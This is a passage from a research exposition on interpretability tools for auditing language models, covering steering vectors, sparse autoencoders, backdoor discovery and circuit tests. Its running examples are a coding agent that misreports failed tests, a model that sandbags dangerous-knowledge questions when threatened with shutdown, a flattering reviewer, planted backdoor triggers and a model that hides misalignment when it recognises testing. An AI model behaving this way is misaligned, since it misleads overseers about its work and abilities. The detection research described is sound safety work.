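The training objective doesn't refer to deception or flattery, so the auditor still has to pick the relevant features from a dictionary of many thousands. One way is to search the features' labels, which another language model writes after reading texts that activate each feature. Labels can be wrong, so researchers often check them by steering, which means changing a feature's activation and observing how the model's output changes. When Anthropic increased the activation of a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the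 model talked about the bridge, which supports the label. However, a label search finds only features for concepts the auditor thinks to search for.

The auditor can instead rank features by how much more active they are on suspicious transcripts than on ordinary text. For the coding agent, this would rank features for test logs and error messages highly, along with any feature for misreporting. If a clean version of the model exists, the auditor can rank features by how much their activity differs between the two versions on the same prompts, as *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) does for backdoors.

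### Why a feature may not match a concept

Even a well-chosen feature may not correspond to a single concept in the model. A method is identifiable if, with enough data, it provably recovers the true underlying factors, apart from their order and scale. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee.

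Suppose a model represents praise along the direction (1, 0) and business along (0, 1), so that praise for a business gives the activation (1, 1). An autoencoder could reconstruct this activation from two features with a value of 1 each, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. It could also learn a single diagonal feature for "praise for a business", which gives an equally good reconstruction with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The objective therefore favours a feature that matches neither of the model's two concepts. An auditor who set the praise feature to zero would see no change in the review of the business plan, because that feature's value is already zero there.

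Joshi and colleagues give a more general reason. A model may encode far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so different combinations of concepts can produce the same activation. An autoencoder that receives only the activation can't identify which combination produced it.

Their alternative, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from the difference between the activations of two texts. The texts don't have to match closely, and nobody has to label what changed. One example compares "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The shape and the object cancel, which leaves differences in attractiveness, colour and texture. With $\delta$ for the difference between the activations, $r$ for the encoder and $q$ for the decoder, training solves

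$$\min_{r,q} \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta - q(r(\delta)) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta) \rVert_1 \le \beta$$

The limit $\beta$ forces the autoencoder to explain each difference with few changes in concepts.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this method, which limits the number of changed concepts directly, recovers the concepts that vary. The proof assumes that the model represents concepts as linear directions and that no more concepts vary than there are dimensions. The pairs must also be diverse enough that, for any two concepts, each sometimes changes without the other.

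In the business plan case, if warm language and inflated judgements vary together in every pair of reviews, the method can't separate flattery from warmth. The pairs can be much less closely matched than patching requires, but a behaviour that is always present still cancels out between the two members of a pair.

Features that mix several functions also make steering less precise. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that steering refusal features made a model better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training but lowered its scores on benchmarks with no apparent connection to refusal.

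### Steering a model that sandbags

*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* (2025) directly tests feature steering on sandbagging, a behaviour for which contrastive pairs are hard to build. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 1,000 multiple-choice questions that measure dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. With a neutral system prompt, it answered 58.6 percent correctly. With a prompt that threatened to shut it down for being too competent and told it to get as many answers wrong as possible, it answered 15.6 percent correctly.

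The researchers then steered the sandbagging model with 15 features from a sparse autoencoder built by the company Goodfire, each at four strengths. Five features had labels related to deception, strategy or testing, and five had labels about expertise, accuracy or following instructions. The other five were controls with unrelated labels, such as pirates and glass. The measure of success was

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{steered}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{sandbagging}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{neutral}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{sandbagging}}}$$

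The table shows the features with the highest recovery, with the accuracy that each figure implies.

| Intervention | Recovery | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control feature for word problems about random selection, turned down | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| Feature for misrepresenting one's true capability, turned down | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Control feature for Japanese emoticons, turned up | 21.8% | 25.0% |
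| Sentence telling the model that it is deployed and safe from shutdown | 83.3% | 51.4% |

The best feature was a control. It is hard to argue that an emoticon feature has something to do with picking a wrong letter, though a feature for random selection could plausibly be related. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. The sandbagging model scored below that, so anything that randomized its answers would appear to recover about 22 percent of its ability. The best features did little better, and the researchers acknowledge that steering may have only added noise.

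The extra sentence worked much better, but the researchers don't expect it to work on a competent sandbagger, which might treat the sentence as a sign of a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* also reports partially uncovering sandbagging in this model by steering evaluation-related features. The results for the control features suggest that partial recovery alone is weak evidence that a feature takes part in sandbagging.

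### Searching for high-impact vectors

Sparse autoencoders learn from large collections of text, so they may lack features that the text rarely activates. A hidden behaviour with a rare trigger could depend on such features. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search for directions with as little as one prompt. They add the same vector $v$ at every token of an early layer and measure how far the activations at a later layer move. For one prompt, a simple form of their objective is

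$$\max_{\lVert v \rVert = R} \; \sum_t \big\lVert h^{\text{later}}_t(v) - h^{\text{later}}_t(0) \big\rVert^2$$

where $h^{\text{later}}_t(v)$ is the later layer's activation at token $t$ with the vector added. The search has four steps:

1. Start from a random vector of length $R$.
2. Adjust it by gradient ascent to increase the objective, keeping its length fixed, until it stops improving.
3. Repeat from new starting points. To get more varied results, require each new vector to be orthogonal (at right angles) to those already found.
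4. Let the model write with each vector added, and read what it produces.

The vector's length has to be fixed because a long enough vector can always change the output greatly by turning it into gibberish. If the vector is too short, nothing interesting happens. In most of their examples, Mack and Turner found a length in between that gave fluent but different text.

Their premise is that if a direction has an unusually large effect for its size, later layers must be using it. Random vectors of the same length mostly changed nothing or made the model rephrase its normal answer. This is partly because, when activations have 2,048 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.02 along any given direction, so it hardly affects the few directions that matter.

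One objection is that the size of an effect depends on how researchers measure it. *An Exploration of the J-Lens* looked for influential directions in Gemma 4 31B. A few directions seemed to dominate when measured by how far they moved the final residual stream. But the model then scales some dimensions down about 30 times more than others, and steering along those directions had little effect. Mack and Turner's objective also measures movement inside the model, so it could reward changes that have little effect on the remaining layers.

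The vectors nevertheless affected more than a single answer. One vector, trained on a prompt unrelated to Minecraft, made a 14B Qwen model interpret questions as being about the game. When asked how to tame a cat, the model recommended feeding the cat raw fish. It gave the same advice for wolves, although the unsteered model correctly answered that wolves need bones. The vector therefore produced a coherent context but also damaged some of the model's knowledge.

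### Backdoors found and missed

In another experiment, Mack and Turner asked Qwen-1.8B, a small model without chat training, for the product of a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7. The prompt began with a similar problem followed only by its final answer, which encouraged the model to answer at once. Of 32 vectors trained on this one prompt, seven made the model work through the steps. One of these raised its accuracy from 11 to 63 percent on problems with other numbers.

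Mack and Turner also trained two backdoors into this model and its chat version. The models solved such problems normally, except that 0 + 0 in the first sum made them say they loved cheese and 0 + 1 made them repeat a hateful message. They then trained 100 vectors for each model on one ordinary problem that contained neither trigger. Eight of the 200 vectors revealed a backdoor. For the base model, three vectors produced the hateful message and two produced the cheese message. For the chat model, two produced the hateful message and one produced the cheese message.

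This is an advantage over guessing triggers, but the researchers knew what they had planted and adjusted the method's settings by hand. Most of the other vectors produced noisy calculations, some mixed with botany, chemistry or street directions. An auditor would notice a hateful message among these but could easily miss something less striking. One vector made the base model repeatedly praise an unnamed product. Mack and Turner could connect this to the cheese backdoor, but an auditor who didn't know about the cheese probably couldn't.

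The search failed on a subtler backdoor. When the first sum was 4 + 2, the model swapped addition and multiplication in its working, so it wrote 8 instead of 6. Mack and Turner tried various settings but found no vector that produced this error in either version of the model. The objective may explain the failure, because switching from arithmetic to an emotional outburst changes much of what the model represents, whereas swapping one operation in otherwise normal working may change very little. Mack and Turner consider this backdoor closer to the cases that worry people most, such as vulnerabilities in generated code. The chemistry sandbagger's wrong letters and the business reviewer's omissions are similarly subtle.

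*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* notes that an unsupervised search may find behaviours nobody thought to look for but can't guarantee finding any particular one. Some behaviours may not correspond to a single vector. Another unsupervised search trained 20 small sets of weight changes to push a 14B Qwen model away from its usual answers. Five corresponded to steering vectors, including ones for preachiness and empathy. Another set made the model rude almost everywhere, but the vector extracted from it did not reproduce the rudeness.

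### Deep causal transcoders

Mack and Turner's method optimises each vector separately, which is slow. Deep causal transcoders instead model how any vector $\theta$ added at an early layer changes a later one:

$$\Delta(\theta) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \, \sigma(v_i \cdot \theta) \, u_i$$

Each term acts as a rule that moves the later activations along the output direction $u_i$ when the added vector points along the input direction $v_i$. The function $\sigma$ and the constant $\alpha_i$ determine how far they move. In a model that hides an ability, for example, one rule might connect "the password is absent" to "suppress the ability". The input directions serve as steering vectors, and researchers can remove an output direction to test what it does.

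The choice of $\sigma$ affects whether the directions are identifiable. If $\sigma(x) = x$, the sum is an ordinary matrix, and many sets of directions give the same matrix unless researchers assume that the directions are orthogonal. Under this assumption, there can't be more directions than dimensions. A squared function can in principle recover directions that aren't orthogonal. An exponential function worked best in experiments, although there is no known proof that it finds the right directions. The exponential version's training objective is close to Mack and Turner's, but the new procedure is much faster. On a 7B model, it learned 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a single GPU.

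One experiment used a mathematics model that solved problems well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, it scored 3 percent on a standard set of problems. The best vector raised this to 23 percent, recovering about a third of the hidden performance. Identifying that vector required an answer key, which an auditor has for chemistry questions but not for the business plan.

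### Power Steering

*Power Steering* (2026) reduces the computation the search needs by treating the layers in between as linear. The layer-to-layer Jacobian $J$ describes how small changes at one layer affect a later one, so adding a small vector $v$ changes the later activations by about $Jv$. The unit vector that makes this change largest is the top right singular vector of $J$. Each subsequent right singular vector has the largest effect among unit vectors orthogonal to all the previous ones. If the later layer's response were exactly linear, these vectors would solve Mack and Turner's problem.

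Calculating all of $J$ would be expensive. Power iteration finds the top vector without doing so, by repeating the step

$$v \leftarrow \frac{J^\top J v}{\lVert J^\top J v \rVert}$$

Suppose $J$ stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and a perpendicular direction by a factor of 1. Before rescaling, each step multiplies the first component by 9 and leaves the second unchanged. If the two start equal, their ratio is 9 to 1 after one step and 81 to 1 after two. A version of this procedure finds several vectors at once. Five steps are usually enough, and each takes about three passes. A pair of layers therefore takes about 15 passes, which is few enough for researchers to search every pair in a model.

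In a small Qwen3 base model with 378 pairs of layers, the best vector raised accuracy on arithmetic problems like Mack and Turner's from 6 to 90 percent. It also helped with longer calculations, but accuracy on hard word problems fell from 79 to 68 percent. The unsteered model already solved 97.5 percent of direct multiplications, so the vector may mainly have helped it read the unusual format. Steering affected open-ended writing less, mostly changing its style and formatting. This is discouraging for the business plan, where the auditor needs to find a change in judgement.

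In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering with contrastive steering on seven evaluations of risks from advanced AI, using Qwen3-14B. Power Steering and Mack and Turner's slower method both steered the model more strongly than vectors from contrastive pairs, and their effects transferred better between evaluations. Power Steering nearly matched Mack and Turner's method on logits and was slightly behind it when a judge model scored sampled answers.

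These results don't show that labels are unnecessary. In a similar comparison described in *Power Steering*, each unsupervised method supplied 12 vectors, and the experimenter chose among them by how far they shifted the logits between two labelled answers on the test questions themselves. The contrastive method supplied only one vector, so the others had more chances to do well. But the contrastive vector never stopped the model from choosing an answer, while the unsupervised vectors made unclear answers much more common at high strengths.

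After finding a vector, researchers still have to work out what it represents. They can read the steered outputs or use the Jacobian lens, which *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes. The lens averages the Jacobian from one layer to the final residual stream over many prompts and positions. Combining this average with the matrix that produces the logits gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Comparing the vector with these directions shows which words it makes the model more likely to write.

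*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested directions for individual words in 19 models. In 18 of them, adding a word's direction made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92 percent of the words tested. The lens is therefore a good guide to vocabulary, but an auditor couldn't tell from words like "promising" and "strong" whether a business plan deserved the praise.

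### Hundreds of vectors with the same effect

*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) starts with a vector from Mack and Turner's method that made a small Qwen chat model answer in Python code. The researcher trained a new vector to produce the same average activations at a later layer while staying orthogonal to the first. The researcher then repeated this, keeping each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and found more than 800 vectors that made the model write code. The effect carried over to other prompts. Someone who found only one of these vectors could easily have called it the model's mechanism for writing code.

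The original vector had a length of 7. The later ones had to be much longer, and those tested at a length of 7 had no effect, so they might be unnatural inputs that happen to trigger code. But they worked on many prompts, and the search found far fewer vectors that made the model answer as an alien species. If the vectors were arbitrary tricks, there would be no obvious reason for some behaviours to have so many more than others. The model might instead represent common features such as code in several redundant ways, but the researcher doubts that it would need 800.

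A third possible explanation is that the orthogonal vectors share a component, and only that component matters. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal but have the same component along (1, 0). In 2,048 dimensions, hundreds of orthogonal vectors could share a component in this way if they were long enough. But averaging them would preserve the shared component, so the average should also produce code. In the experiment, averaging the first three or the first 20 new vectors did not produce code, and averaging the first two did so only some of the time.

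If the later activations responded linearly and each of 20 vectors changed them in the same way, the average of the vectors would too. The failure of the averages suggests that the vectors work through nonlinear effects that appear only near full strength.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument that behaviour can't single out one vector. If a vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

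$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $v$. This is correct when the response is linear, but it doesn't explain the code vectors, because averaging would preserve the effect of the vectors it describes.

Their main experiment added random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including truthfulness and agreeableness. Classifiers found that this made little difference to the text produced by two models. Random vectors usually do little, so this is weaker evidence than finding hundreds of orthogonal vectors that each work alone. However, in a separate test, longer random vectors moved the Qwen model's logits about as far as the steering vector did. For formality, the random vectors moved them by 40.9 and the steering vector by 43.7.

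Different training methods can also give different vectors for sycophancy. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that in Llama 3.2 3B, vectors trained at a single layer were nearly orthogonal to the same layer's vectors from joint training across all layers. According to the paper, later layers influence each vector during joint training, so it doesn't necessarily reflect how the model works at that vector's layer.

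### What a model can do and why it does it

A successful steering vector shows that a model can behave in some way when researchers alter its activations, but the model may never behave that way on its own. In one test from *Power Steering*, Qwen3-8B normally wrote a letter in the voice of a Victorian lighthouse keeper, but one vector made it refuse. The vector more likely activated the model's general ability to refuse than a hidden rule against such letters. That ability is common enough for a search to find it on an unrelated prompt.

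Similarly, if a vector raises the suspected sandbagger's chemistry score, that doesn't prove the model was sandbagging. It shows that the model can do better, but not why it was doing worse. The two small models whose arithmetic improved under steering from 11 to 63 percent and from 6 to 90 percent were not sandbagging. Their prompts encouraged immediate answers, and the vectors made them work step by step.

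Explaining what a model does by itself requires evidence from unsteered runs. *Power Steering* measured how strongly the directions of its steering vectors appeared in unsteered activations. The best arithmetic vector's direction was 3.68 times as strong as random directions on arithmetic prompts but only 0.60 times as strong on prompts without mathematics, which suggests that it has a role in normal processing. The unsteered model still got nearly all the arithmetic prompts wrong, so the direction's presence alone doesn't explain when the model works step by step.

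The researcher suggests testing the 800 code vectors by having the model write code many times without steering and checking whether any of the vectors' directions appear. If one appeared whenever the model wrote code, and removing it stopped the model from writing code, there would be much stronger evidence that the direction is part of the mechanism. The same test on the coding agent would require runs in which the agent lies without steering.

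## What can be verified without a contrastive pair

Suppose an auditor has traced the coding agent's false reports to 20 attention heads and wants to claim that this circuit produces the lies. The claim has four parts. The circuit is necessary if the agent stops lying without it, and sufficient if it still produces the lie when the rest of the model carries no information about the case. It is specific if removing it leaves other abilities intact. It is a single circuit if one mechanism produces all the false reports, rather than several that the search has merged.

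| Part of the claim | Test with a contrastive pair | Replacement without one |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Give the circuit its activations from the other prompt | Ablate the circuit and count how often the behaviour remains |
| Sufficiency | Copy the circuit's activations into the other prompt | Ablate everything outside the circuit, or add a direction to a run without the behaviour |
| Specificity | Repeat the necessity test on other tasks, each with its own pairs | Ablate the circuit and measure accuracy on other tasks |
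| Singleness | Find a circuit for each kind of example and test it on the other kinds | Cluster the attribution scores of individual examples |

The lack of a contrastive pair weakens the sufficiency test most and the specificity test least. The specificity test measures effects on other tasks, and these can be ordinary tasks with known answers. When an ablation replaces the pair in any test, the result also depends on the ablation's reference value.

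### Backups that hide a necessary component

To test whether the 20 heads are necessary for the lie, the auditor can replace their activations with averages, let the agent write 50 new reports, and have a program compare each one with the test log. If 30 reports were false before and only 5 are false now, the heads probably matter, as long as the other 45 are honest and not gibberish. If 28 are still false, the heads may normally produce the lie anyway, because other components may have taken over.

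Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this problem with a standard example from the study of causation. Two people, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at the same bottle. Suzy's rock gets there sooner and breaks the bottle before Billy's can hit it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw appears to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, her throw does make a difference.

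The equivalent in a model is to hold some later components at their original values, so that they can't compensate. If $W$ is the set of components held fixed, the necessity effect becomes

$$Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

Suppose a head adds 4 to the metric, and a backup adds 3 only when that head fails. Patching the head lowers the metric from 4 to 3, so its score is 1. If we hold the backup at 0, patching the head lowers the metric from 4 to 0, so its score is 4.

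In GPT-2 small's circuit for names, the ordinary necessity effect was 0.14 for the name mover heads and 0.74 for their backups, so ranking heads by this score would have put the backups first. Researchers rarely know in advance which components to hold fixed, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over many sets of patched and fixed components. With this averaging, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

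The values $W(a)$ come from the original prompt. Only $M(a')$ needs a second prompt, and a reference value could take its place. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used prompt pairs throughout, so they didn't test this version. It would also work only on a fixed text, because the stored values no longer match once the ablated agent starts writing different words.

Their search method, JuntaLearner, also patches many heads together, so that a head and its backup can fail together. In all three models tested, starting with large sets of heads and gradually shrinking them gave better circuits than scoring heads one at a time. Holding every eligible later component fixed made the circuits worse on every measure in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, and in a Qwen model it improved specificity but worsened the other measures. An auditor without pairs might therefore do better to ablate heads in groups.

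### Sufficiency and dormant pathways

Testing sufficiency by ablation means holding everything outside the circuit fixed, and 20 heads are unlikely to produce a whole test report on their own. It is more practical to find a direction associated with lying and add it to honest runs. If the agent then lies, the direction seems sufficient, although an intervention can produce the expected output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

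Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with patching along a single direction. Instead of copying a whole activation from prompt A into prompt B, the experimenter copies only its value along a direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Their toy network outputs the same number $x$ that it receives. It has three hidden values, $x$, 0 and $x$, and computes its output as

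$$0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The output does not depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always 0 without patching, so only $h_3$ normally determines the output. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that points equally towards $h_1$ and $h_2$, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the patch succeeds completely without changing $h_3$.

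Patching works because the direction combines two unrelated parts. The part along $h_1$ differs between inputs but is disconnected from the output. The part along $h_2$ could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it never varies on normal inputs. Patching uses the difference in the disconnected part to activate the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They chose an MLP between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and trained a direction in it to swap the information about which name comes first. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7 percent. Without the disconnected part, the reduction was only 13.5 percent, and patching the MLP's entire activation slightly increased the logit difference. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. A direction in the residual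 stream passed the test, reducing the logit difference by 140.7 percent, which reversed its sign, and by 127.5 percent without the disconnected part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the test can reject correct explanations. In the toy network, $h_3$ alone is plainly the right direction, but they calculate that removing its disconnected part reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8. This leaves a shorter direction. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the output to 5, but does the same for the misleading direction, so this network is too simple to settle whether the test works.

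They also point out that patching in GPT-2 small's MLPs changed at most 4.2 percent of the model's answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. That objection is weaker against Makelov and colleagues' other experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Patching along the trained directions often changed the answer in that experiment, and the effect disappeared without the disconnected part.

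An auditor who wants to know how the agent normally lies has to rule out routes it doesn't normally use. Checking whether the altered activation looks natural doesn't help much. In Liu and Chen's tests with planted pathways, the distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying misleading successes on the gender task (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46). A better check is to restrict each later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same output, then measure how much of the decision disappears. This identified misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of their normal range. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

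This check needs no matched prompts. For the coding agent, the auditor would record each neuron's activation range in runs where the agent lies without steering, then test whether steering still makes the agent lie when each neuron is kept within its range.

### Damage to other tasks

A circuit can be necessary for lying because it is necessary for almost everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this with two scores. "Kill" is the damage from patching the circuit, as a fraction of the damage from patching every candidate head. "Net" subtracts the average damage to a set $T$ of other tasks:

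$$\text{net} = \min(1, \text{kill}) - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max(0, \text{kill}_j)$$

If a circuit has a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and scores of 0.5 and −0.2 on two others, the negative score counts as zero, so improving one task can't make up for damaging another. The average damage to the other two tasks is therefore 0.25, and the net score is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65.

The two scores can differ widely. In Qwen3-1.7B, circuits from integrated gradients matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but their net scores were negative for three. The highest-ranked heads in these circuits recurred across tasks. Averaged over fifteen combinations of model and task, weighted toward small circuits, JuntaLearner and Matryoshka attribution scored almost the same on faithfulness (0.59 and 0.58), but JuntaLearner scored higher on net (0.48 and 0.36). Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute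 such differences to training, since Matryoshka attribution trains for faithfulness and JuntaLearner trains for kill.

Li and Subramani's specificity test is easier to use without pairs. They used altered prompts to find their circuits, but then ablated each circuit by setting it to zero and measured accuracy on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits. They also measured consistency, the share of each example's circuit that is also in the circuit for the whole task. They included a component in the task's circuit if it ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of the examples.

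| Circuits made of | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

These figures are for integrated gradients, and RelP gave a similar contrast. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent, but ablating the circuit for addition harmed logic about as much as ablating the circuit for logic. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were entire MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were far more specific but barely recurred from one example to the next. In preliminary tests on one model, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

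Li and Subramani note that finding shared components doesn't necessarily mean the search failed, since a model may reuse the same components for many tasks. But the results are still hard for an auditor to use, because twenty heads that seem to produce lies may serve many other tasks, and most of the neurons behind one lie may not be involved in the next.

### One mechanism or several?

Low consistency may mean that different examples use different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the usual tests can miss this. They built a dataset of half arithmetic and half entity binding, a task that requires the model to remember which object is in which box. They then searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, keeping the top 5 percent of connections.

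| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic circuit fails on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit fails on arithmetic, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. The circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. In this mixture circuit, 28 percent of the connections appear in both separate circuits, 15 percent only in the arithmetic circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 percent in neither. It is largely the two circuits joined together, which can't be inferred from its high faithfulness.

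Even within one task, a circuit that works on one variant may fail on another. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three names instead of two or in the passive instead of the active voice, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In only 43 pairs did each variant's circuit also work on the other variant. Another 86 pairs transferred in one direction only, and 7 in neither. In one Qwen model, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. One-way transfer is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only overlap. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms.

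The coding agent's lies could also have different causes. It might misreport some failures because it expects no one to check, and others because it habitually ends reports with good news. Averaging attribution scores over all its false reports would combine the two, and a mechanism behind only a few lies might not show up in the average at all.

Rai and colleagues' remedy is to group the examples before averaging:

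1. Compute attribution scores for every connection on each example.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 percent of the total score, and mark every connection as in or out.
3. Compress these long lists to 20 numbers per example and cluster them.
4. Find a separate circuit for each cluster.

On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained examples of only one task. Within a task, clustering worked well only for variants whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction. For the seven such pairs, between 87 and 100 percent of examples landed in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50 percent by chance. In four of the seven, the clusters' circuits also clearly worked on different variants, compared with two of the seven for random groups. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, clustering was not consistently better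 than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also set the number of clusters within a task to the known number of variants, which an auditor wouldn't know.

The grouping needs no labels, so an auditor could try it on single-prompt attribution scores from false reports. But Rai and colleagues measured faithfulness by ablating with counterfactual prompts and comparing the correct answer with the counterfactual one, so their results don't show that anyone could confirm the clusters without pairs.

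Clustering also can't detect several mechanisms operating at once on the same example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and describes it as a deeper problem than statistical noise, because several incompatible explanations can each fit the same experiments. More data of the same kind doesn't help, so the paper recommends more targeted interventions, such as ablating one candidate mechanism while holding another fixed.

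### Does validation bring the cost back?

Auditors who only want a tool that works can use a deception probe to raise an alarm without knowing how the model deceives, but they may need that knowledge to check whether the probe detects deception. The online essay *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that such tools postpone the work of understanding the model until the tools are validated.

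The essay objects to probes for deception partly because reliable labels are lacking. If a model is prompted to deceive, the probe may also detect traces of the prompt rather than the deception. A high score on a model organism is informative only when compared with the scores of harmless models, which may differ in the length, style or language of their answers. Finetuning by another method may shift the scores too. The essay doesn't object to probes for jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety training), where people can judge success from the text. It also allows that extensive behavioural tests may be enough for deception.

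Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends building useful tools on partial understanding. It proposes validating them on proxy tasks, which give objective feedback and stand in for a goal that researchers can't yet measure. In its main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the model showed misaligned behaviour in roughly 8 percent of cases. A single contrastive pair produced a better vector than the more elaborate methods they had tried.

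This is a practical success, though Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to verify whether such a change comes from reduced test awareness rather than side effects of the steering. It also warns against relying too heavily on a proxy, such as a benchmark that a lie detector could pass just by recognising explicit admissions. Checking a benchmark for this flaw requires some of the labels that are missing, according to the essay, so the reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

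The most promising proxy tasks for the coding agent are predictions about its behaviour. Google DeepMind suggests looking for a minimal prompt change that stops a model from acting deceptively. Suppose attribution suggests that the agent's false reports depend on its conclusion that nobody will check. Then adding "The overseer will rerun the tests" to the prompt should reduce the number of false reports, while adding "The overseer will archive the report" should not. A program can count the false reports without anyone deciding whether the agent intended to deceive.

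If the prediction succeeds, the auditor has found something close to a contrastive pair, which they couldn't write at the start because they didn't know what to change. The result supports the explanation of what controls the false reports, but it doesn't establish the agent's motive or confirm which components are responsible. The auditor still has to test the components directly.

### Checks that remain

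Removing any 20 heads does some damage, so the auditor needs random controls. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) matches random features to the chosen ones by number and layer, so that only their meaning differs. For directions, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a direction fitted to shuffled labels to test whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect. It also uses a random direction with the same statistical spread as real activations to test whether any typical direction would produce the effect.

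A more drastic control is to apply an interpretability method to a network with random weights. Attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of such networks. The title of *Dead Salmons* refers to a similar result in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

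A network with random weights can't write a test report, true or false, so the auditor could instead randomise only some layers or use a partly trained version of the model, which *Dead Salmons* also suggests. *Dead Salmons* regards passing such tests as a low bar. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) likewise calls for independent tests of what a finding implies, along with positive controls that show what those tests can detect. If the auditor's method can't find a lying mechanism planted in a similar model, its failure to find one in the coding agent is weak evidence that the agent has none.

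An auditor can also measure collateral damage without a pair, but the result depends on which other tasks they test. Unchanged arithmetic performance would be weak evidence that the 20 heads are specific to lying. Better controls are tasks that closely resemble the behaviour, such as reporting tests that really passed or summarising a log for someone who asks what went wrong. For the chemistry sandbagger, ablating the right components should raise its chemistry score without changing its biology score. As with steering, a higher score alone wouldn't prove sandbagging, so the auditor could also try the ablation on a model known to do its best.

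Held-out transcripts can be used to check whether an explanation fits only the cases used to find it. The auditor could choose a neuron using some of the agent's runs, then use its activation to predict which of 20 new reports are false. If half of them are false, guessing would get at least 16 right only about 0.6 percent of the time. But with 257 candidate neurons, one or two would reach that score by luck, so the auditor must choose the neuron before looking at the new reports. A successful prediction shows only a correlation, so the auditor must also run an ablation test on the neuron.

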